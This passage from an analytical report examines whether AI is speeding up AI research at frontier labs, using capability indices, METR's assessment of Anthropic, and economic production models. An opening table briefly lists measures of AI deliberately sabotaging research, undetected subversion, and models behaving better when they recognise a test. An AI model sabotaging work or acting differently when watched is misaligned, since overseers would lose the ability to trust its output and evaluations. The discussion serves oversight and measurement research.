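| Share of deliberate AI sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Test setting is easier than real work |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Model behaves better when it recognises a test |
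| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Gains have causes other than AI |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Priorities change for other reasons |
| Defects in AI-made work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Narrow definition of a defect |
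| Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Successful subversion goes unnoticed |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Company relabels researchers as product staff |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High | Company draws the categories to suit itself |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Chip prices and training runs change |
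| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Approval is a formality |

A company could routinely report several measures of its activity, because it already has the data in its accounts, payroll and access settings. Compute's share of R&D spending is among the easiest to report. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on compute, the share is 80%. But if it doubles its compute spending for a larger training run, the share rises to 89%, even if AI has not taken over any work. It would help to report separately how much compute the company's own agents use.

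Headcount is just as easy to report and can be misleading in the other direction. AI may make each researcher more valuable until the last parts of the job are automated, so a company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed almost none.

Companies might overstate their level of automation to impress investors, or understate it to keep regulators away. The amount of code produced is especially easy to inflate, since anyone can ask an agent to write more. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, which makes distortion harder. For example, a company that understated its use of agents would also have to hide the compute those agents used.

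The metrics that are hardest to fake also tend to reveal the most to competitors. If rivals learned that a company had moved a third of its chips from one kind of training to another, they could guess which kind was working. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

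Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets, but they could not show whether a particular company had crossed its threshold. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls this information patchy.

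Even complete and accurate records could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might automate nearly all of its research and still wait for people to choose the direction. If AI then took over that choice too, the records of who does what would hardly change, but progress could become much faster.

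## Compressing years of progress into one

If AI is speeding up a company's research overall, the company's models should be improving faster, regardless of what one finds in its records of code and working hours. An evaluator can check this by scoring successive models and comparing the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. METR did so at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how the evaluator scores the models and which period it treats as normal.

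### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark saturates too soon to track progress for long, so evaluators combine many benchmarks into capability indices. The best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

A plain average would not do, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, a statistical model estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every test together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to match the ECI's scale:

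P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program adjusts all the values at once until the predicted results are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose model X scores 60% on an old benchmark, model Z scores 70% on a newer one, and neither has taken the other's test. Model Y has taken both, scoring 95% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one. The program can use Y's two scores to estimate how much harder the new benchmark is, and so place X and Z on the same scale.

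The numbers on that scale are a convention, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The two models came out about 14 months apart, a rate of nearly 18 points a year. One slope can be twice as steep as another, but a model with a score of 160 is not twice as capable as one with a score of 80.

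Suppose that, on a question of difficulty 145, every five points of ability double the odds of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 145 gets it right 50% of the time, a model at 155 80% of the time, and a model at 170 97% of the time. The score on this question levels off near 100%, but the index can keep rising as long as harder questions remain.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of the ECI. He reports that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This mistake stretches the earlier and later slopes by the same factor, so it does not change the acceleration.

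### Fitting the slopes

To estimate acceleration, an evaluator plots the scores of the leading models against their dates, picks a date when the trend may have changed (the breakpoint), and fits a straight line on each side of it. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

A trend with a break in it will nearly always fit past data better than a single straight line, even if the break is only noise. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI guarded against this by fitting eight curves to the early data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different rules for choosing models. One version filled in the days between releases, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster when it does not.

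On three of four measures, including the ECI, two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this measure.

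### Two breakpoints, two answers

Anthropic gave slopes for several breakpoints when it published its index results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two of those slopes show how much the choice of breakpoint matters.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

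Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubles the acceleration. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the difference comes from the later ones. Both later lines rise by about 11 points by the release of Mythos Preview, but one starts at Opus 4.5, 134 days before that release, and the other starts at Opus 4.6, 61 days before it.

The figure of 4.3 therefore depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. A line through Anthropic's eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above the line. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier and could not show whether the frontier's trend had changed.

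Todd considered several explanations for the jump. It could be chance, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging behind its competitors. The company could also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat at the same pace. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Todd thought chance and extra compute were more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI was speeding up research.

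Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. By that account, even the largest jump in its data was not evidence that AI had automated research.

Mythos Preview was a large jump for Anthropic, but outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale put it at about 161, roughly on trend for the industry. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both results come from the same Anthropic data.

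### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the autumn METR had more models to plot, including some that the public could not see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data.

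*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check might have helped show whether the company had sped up one kind of research to the detriment of the other.

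In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did earlier. The other analyses gave quite different results.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
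| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, and changing these in reasonable ways could produce an acceleration as low as 1.1.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its models started higher and have improved more slowly than the main analysis suggests. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If so, the other companies' scores would distort the comparison, and 1.4 could be too low.

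Most but not all of the team reached the overall judgement, which applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives a broader version of the judgement, that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR is uncertain how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to capability in the wider world.

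METR then had to decide how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against one of Todd's explanations for the jump in the spring. METR's guess that AI's share is about 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, not in late 2025.

METR's interviews did not settle how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. So the 80% mostly reflects people working faster with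 AI.

### How much the redacted evidence can support

METR had also seen intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which Anthropic redacted. The index was not its main evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz infers that METR was free to make only part of its argument publicly, and that its full case is stronger.

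That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The missing pages might therefore not remove the doubt. METR's researchers were informed and saw more than anyone else outside the company, but readers cannot check their judgement.

There are some reasons to trust it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

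Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Outsiders who want to know whether the threshold has been crossed therefore have to rely on the index more than METR did.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

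Google DeepMind reported the opposite result a few weeks earlier. The company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

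Argon raises the same problem as Mythos Preview. Each is a single model above the trend line, and each has an explanation other than AI speeding up research. Google DeepMind treated Argon as an exception to a steady trend, while Anthropic published slopes that allowed for a new trend. Without the scores from Google DeepMind's index, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's method would have found an acceleration there too.

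In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors, and links this to a faster launch schedule.

Both statements could be true. AI might be a major factor in keeping progress steady, if the trend would otherwise have slowed as easy discoveries ran out. Launches could also become more frequent without progress speeding up. A company that used to release one model a year with a gain of 16 points could release four a year, each with a gain of 4, and its rate of progress would be unchanged. Progress at Google DeepMind may also have sped up after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking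 loosely. An interview remark is much weaker evidence than a trend, but the company measured this trend itself, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

### Which years count as normal

METR's baseline is the actual rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It may differ from both baselines in Anthropic's policy, which are the expected rate without AI and the fastest earlier rate.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. For example, a company might start level with the rest of the industry at 140 points. Over the next two years, the industry's best models reach 155 and then 170, while the company's reach 150 and then 170. The company's yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20, but it has only caught up. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because other companies have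 already shown what is possible. If the company had gained 15 points in each of its best earlier years, measuring against those years would give an acceleration of 1.33 instead of 2.

The baseline could also overstate the pace of progress without AI, because Anthropic's staff were already using coding agents during 2025. If AI raised progress by an average of 10% over the baseline period, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 2.1 when measured against progress without AI. The estimate is so close to 2 that a small correction in either direction could change the conclusion about whether the pace has doubled.

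A baseline from before 2024 would be even worse. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the one before it, so that baseline would have shown a doubling well before agents did much research. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the acceleration on the ECI came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. If so, a company can double its pace without any help from AI, and has done so recently. This is a good reason to compare the present with the fastest earlier period, as Anthropic's policy now does.

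Another difficulty is that the speedup from AI depends on how fast progress would have been without it, which no benchmark can measure. If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic's rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2. The present rate is only 1.67 times that, so AI would not have doubled Anthropic's pace. If progress would instead have slowed to 0.9 without AI, the present rate would be 2.2 times the expected one, and AI would account for 110% of the increase.

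### Whether equal steps are equal progress

Measuring acceleration on an index also means assuming that a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 140, 150 and 170. The second year brought twice as much progress as the first. Now change the scale so that each point above 150 counts for half as much. The scores become 140, 150 and 160, which keeps the models in the same order but removes the acceleration.

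Test results should help decide between two such scales, but may not help much. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the index evidence, since collecting more scores from the same benchmarks would not remove it. It also separates the index from the 81x example in Anthropic's policy, which uses effective compute. The two measures give the same acceleration only if multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of index points.

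Saturation makes ability estimates particularly unreliable at the top of the scale. In the earlier example, where five points doubled the odds of success, a model at 170 answered 97% of such questions correctly, and a model at 175 would answer 98.5%. That difference of 1.5 percentage points would count as five points of ability, or about four months of progress at 15.5 points a year. A few questions with wrong answer keys could change the estimate by as much. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

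An index can also miss the abilities that matter most for automating research. Anthropic's August risk assessment described an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month of progress. Commenting on the assessment, Mowshowitz points to the model's big jump on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that the index score is too low because Anthropic did not give a model meant for internal use a full range of general skills. If he is right, a company's models could get much better at AI research while their index scores barely rose.

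An index can also overstate the acceleration in skills such as deciding which experiments are worth running, if progress has sped up mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Agreement between the ECI and time horizons is less reassuring than it looks because both rely mostly on checkable tasks in programming and mathematics.

### When a jump becomes a trend

METR's assessment covered about a year of faster progress, while Anthropic's policy sets no minimum for how long a doubling must last. A reason to wait is that a single jump can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress for quite some time. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off gain of 5.8 points and progress had then returned to 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would still have gained 19.4 points in the year of the jump, 1.4 times the usual amount. Averaged over two years, the gain would have been 1.2 times the usual amount.

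It takes several more models to tell the two apart. Suppose Anthropic's scores after Mythos Preview either went back to rising by 15.5 points a year or kept rising by 28.8. After six months, the two lines would be less than 7 points apart. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7, so a single model's score could be off by more than 4 points in either direction. One new model would be weak evidence, and a company that released only two frontier models a year might need most of a year to be reasonably sure.

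Including internal models helps show sooner whether a change in the rate of progress is lasting. Mowshowitz accepts that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the results from public models alone. He thinks this explanation fails once internal models are included, which also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

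Those models have no release date, so METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could first use them. Internal use can begin months before public release. If an evaluator dated the older models by public release and the newer ones by internal use, the newer models would move to the left on the chart and the recent slope would look too steep.

The later data also help settle the argument over Anthropic's two breakpoints. Anthropic's figure of 1.86, with the break at Opus 4.5, is close to METR's 1.9 from seven months later, while 4.3 is well above the top of METR's interval. A company that relied on the steeper slope in April would have greatly overestimated how fast it was progressing, though it would probably have missed a real change if it had dismissed Mythos Preview as a fluke.

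Even a year of faster progress may not last. Popst suggests that companies are scaling up expensive new training methods from very low starting points. If a method uses 1% of a company's training compute, its share can grow because the compute spent on it can increase tenfold a year for two years. Once the method uses most of the chips, its compute can grow only as fast as the company's total. METR saw figures for training compute in each area of Anthropic's work, which should have helped it look for this pattern, but the public cannot see what it found. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders will have to wait for the next few models to see whether the faster trend continues.

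## From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computer chips, and AI does not directly give a company more of those. The speedup needed depends mainly on how well extra research work can make up for a limited supply of chips. A fourfold speedup is enough to double progress on some reasonable assumptions, but on others no speedup, however large, would double it.

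### A simple production model

Economists use a formula called a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. Cotra uses two production functions to work backwards from faster progress to faster researchers.

Capability can be measured as effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gains. In Anthropic's example, both normally triple each year. If training compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress.

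In the second, algorithmic gains come from research labour and experiment compute. People think of ideas and write the code, and chips run the tests. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, which has the same form as Kwa's simplest model:

rate of algorithmic progress = L^a × E^(1 − a)

L is effective research labour and E is experiment compute, both relative to the company's usual trend, so L = 1 and E = 1 give the usual rate. The exponent a is labour's share. If labour and compute count equally, a is one half, and doubling either one alone multiplies the rate by only 1.41. Tripling the rate without extra compute then requires L = 9, because the square root of 9 is 3.

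Let w be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, which is one half in Anthropic's example. Then:

overall acceleration = w × L^a × E^(1 − a) + (1 − w)

With a and w at one half and experiment compute on its usual trend, the results are:

| Labour uplift | Rate of algorithmic progress | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.21 |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5 |
| 9x | 3x | 2 |
| 12x | 3.46x | 2.23 |
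| 40x | 6.32x | 3.66 |

Kwa's central estimate, based on the volume of code, is a 2.5x uplift, which would give an acceleration of about 1.3. The 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report would give an acceleration of 2.2, close to METR's estimate of about 2.

That match may be a coincidence, because L is the uplift in value, which most surveys don't measure. It treats AI's help as if it made everyone faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. Suppose the staff's 12x is instead an uplift on new tasks, and that they spend half their time on work that AI speeds up. AI would then make that half 23 times as fast, by the formulas in METR's example of the engineer, but the uplift in value would be only 4.8x. Overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast, not 2.2.

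### Why the required uplift keeps rising

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks that doubling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure assumes that algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure assumes half. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain, she widens the range to 2 to 3, then squares both ends to get a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

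This is only enough to start the faster pace, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to offset this, but it continues at roughly the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is about 10x after several months of faster progress, but says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

The requirement rises faster the more quickly ideas get harder to find. For a rough calibration, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. If so, effort has to triple each year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate.

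Now suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, which takes a 4x labour uplift. Efficiency then grows 9x a year instead of 3x, and to sustain that, effort has to grow 9x a year too. Hiring and chips supply 3x of that growth, so AI has to supply the other 3x. Because labour counts for only half of effort, the labour uplift has to grow 9x a year, which takes it from 4x to Cotra's 10x in five months.

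If the algorithmic rate had tripled, the required uplift would start at 9x and pass 50x in the same five months. Even at the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for the returns to research effort, the required uplift would pass 20x. Anthropic's staff report far smaller uplifts. Cotra's 10x therefore fits the low end of her starting range much better than the high end. If algorithms at Anthropic have been improving three times as fast for months, something besides AI has probably helped, and experiment compute is an obvious candidate.

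### Changing the assumptions

The next table gives the labour uplift needed at the start to double overall progress. Each row changes one assumption of the basic case.

| Assumption | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 9x |
| Training compute normally grows 5x a year, not 3x | 12x |
| Algorithms normally improve 10x a year, not 3x | 6.1x |
| Training compute speeds up from 3x to 4.5x a year | 6.9x |
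| Experiment compute is twice its usual trend | 4.5x |
| Labour's share is 0.55 | 7.4x |
| Labour's share is one third | 27x |

The second and third rows are both within the range of published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year since 2010, and estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year. The more compute normally contributes to total progress, the more researchers must speed up to produce the same overall acceleration, because their work accounts for a smaller share of the total.

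Labour's share matters most. Anthropic suggests that doubling progress would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, while Redwood Research guesses about fivefold. Labour's share may also explain much of this gap, since in this model Anthropic's figure implies a share of about 0.3 and Redwood's implies about 0.7.

One way to estimate the share is to look at spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in output from adding 1% more of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put the required uplift at 27x. But the rule describes small changes, such as 1% more research labour, so a company's budget may be a poor guide to the gain from nine times as much.

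The basic case also assumes that AI speeds up every part of a researcher's work. Suppose it speeds up only coding, which took half her time before AI. If each project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding cannot make her more than twice as fast, so overall progress speeds up by at most 21%. If she can change her mix of work, as in Kwa's simplest model, she can reach a 9x uplift, but only if AI makes her coding 81 times as fast.

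*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) extends this idea to all research tasks. In its model, better AI does more research work per chip and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, running more copies of an AI model cannot make up for the human-only tasks. A company would gain more from an AI model that could take over one of those tasks than from a version of its current model that needed much less compute.

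### Can research labour replace chips?

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always compensate for scarce chips. The opposing view is that some ideas can only be tested with large experiments, so beyond some point better researchers would just spend longer waiting for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware.

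AI researchers have tended to agree that chips are the main constraint. When interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers to imagine abundant AI labour, most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so more labour would not speed things up enormously.

Kwa's σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, can also describe how easily labour replaces chips. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 the production function is Cobb-Douglas.

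Whether overall progress can double may depend on σ. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of algorithmic progress, which would speed up overall progress by at most 1.5 times. A 10x uplift would speed it up by 1.4 times. If AI doubled overall progress without extra chips, that would be evidence against a bottleneck this tight.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and employees. They had 27 observations, from various years between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, that suggests one can replace the other.

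They got two contradictory estimates of σ. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which would lower the uplift needed for a doubling to about 5.8x. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero no amount of extra labour helps.

The answers differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. As the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, companies bought more compute, which we would expect if it replaced labour. But experiments near the scale of the largest models rose in price faster than wages, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests they could not do without them.

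Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define the categories differently. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value would not affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

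AI might also ease the bottleneck by getting more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's second model holds fixed how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If AI is better at this, the same chips can run more useful tests. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage on TasteVal held for all of Anthropic's research, it would have the same effect as extra experiment compute, and the uplift needed for a doubling would fall from 9x to 3.9x. But TasteVal uses small, well-defined problems, and large experiments are most needed where the results of small ones are misleading.

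Chips would limit progress even at a company that had automated all its research. Forethought estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If algorithms account for half of normal progress and training compute grows as usual, an eightfold software speedup makes overall progress only 4.5 times as fast. That is slightly below the fivefold acceleration that OpenAI uses as a lagging indicator for its Critical level.

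### Dividing the credit between AI and chips

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, because a company can run far more experiments without enlarging the training run of its main model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them correspondingly more chips for experiments. Some of the acceleration should then be attributed to the extra chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, AI's share on a logarithmic scale is 55%. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives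 44%.

The share of a speedup credited to AI also depends on the order in which the contributions are counted. If AI makes researchers 4 times as productive and the company also quadruples its experiment compute, software progress becomes 4 times as fast. AI alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra chips alone 1.9 times. AI therefore accounts for 1.1 of the total increase of 3 (38%) if it is added first, and 2.1 (71%) if it is added after the chips.

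No measurement can settle which of these is correct, because AI and chips each make the other more useful, so an evaluator has to choose a comparison. If she asks how much slower progress would be without AI but with the same chips, the answer is 71%. But according to Tadepalli, the company added the chips because AI had made them more useful. Without AI it might have added none, in which case the whole acceleration depends on AI.

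Tadepalli's split is more useful for deciding how to slow the acceleration. If experiments contribute nearly half of it, restricting companies' research compute would have a large effect even if AI were the original cause. He favours regulation of that kind. His estimate also assumes that Anthropic could easily expand its experiment compute. If it had to take chips from training or customers, it would have added fewer to experiments, and AI's share would be higher. If Anthropic published its compute allocation for each month since 2024, outsiders could see whether its experiment compute rose above the earlier trend.

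### Hiring, new methods and one-off gains

Hiring is easier to assess because a company knows how many researchers it has. Only hiring above the usual trend can explain an acceleration, since the baseline already includes the usual hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two to three times a year at frontier developers. If a company that normally grew 2.5-fold a year grew fourfold instead, it would have 1.6 times as many people as expected. Even if the new employees were all as productive as the old ones, overall progress in the basic model would be only 13% faster. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have reached its present speed by hiring any number of people.

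New training methods, such as those behind the first reasoning models, are harder to separate from AI's contribution. A developer could list its largest algorithmic gains of the past year and record who proposed each one, who implemented it and how many alternatives the team tried first. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced.

A list like this would still miss much of AI's effect. A researcher may come up with a new method herself, but do so in March rather than September because agents tested forty ideas for her that failed. The advance counts as human, though AI brought it forward by six months. Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify came from human research, but AI could still have sped up that research considerably in this way.

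AI can also cause a gain that cannot continue. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model development until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose two processes each use half of a training budget, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls by 45%. Making that process infinitely efficient would save only another 5% of the original cost. Likewise, a program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Even if AI caused all of these gains, they would be weak evidence that more will follow.

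### Comparisons that would help

The most direct test would be to withhold the newest model from randomly chosen teams for two months and compare their results with the other teams'. The outcome compared should be something the company values, such as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given score, rather than the number of experiments or lines of code. This would measure the gain from the newest model over the previous one.

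But a company has few research teams, and their results vary widely. Suppose luck typically makes a team's progress differ by a factor of two from one period to the next. With ten teams in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would extend by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The trial could detect a fourfold effect on research output but not a 30% one. It would also tend to understate the effect, because teams without the new model would still use code and findings from teams that had it.

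Comparing teams that already use AI to different degrees would cost much less, but teams whose work is easy to check probably use more AI and may progress faster anyway. It would be better to compare each team's progress before and after a new model arrives. If teams that use AI heavily speed up more than light users each time, AI is a likely cause. The company would have to check that those teams did not receive more chips or staff at the same time. Chan and colleagues think even outsiders could use public sources to estimate a whole company's headcount and how it distributes its compute.

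Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how far chips limit research by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they answered 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times as much, labour and chips would count about equally, as in the basic model. If they answered 1.1, 1.1 and 2, more of either would help little without more of the other. Managers might misjudge this too, but they make similar choices whenever they ask for a budget.

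An evaluator can also compare observed progress with a forecast. She would use data from before coding agents to estimate how compute and headcount affected progress, then apply those estimates to current compute and headcount. Suppose past trends imply a gain of 15 points on a capability index, extra chips and hiring raise the forecast to 18, and the company gains 30. AI may explain some of the 12 points above the forecast, but so may a new training method, luck or a distorted index.

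She can learn more from where and when the excess appears. If AI is the cause, the gains should be largest in work that models do well, such as speeding up code, and should come after better models become available inside the company. If chips are the cause, the gains should be largest in research that needs big experiments and should come after new hardware is delivered. Making these predictions beforehand would keep her from fitting the explanation to the results.

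### What "plausible" requires

Anthropic's policy requires much less than any of these comparisons would provide. It has to be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering. The words "plausible" and "substantially" both make this condition easier to meet, so an evaluator who thought there was a 30% chance that AI had caused half of the doubling could reasonably say that it was met.

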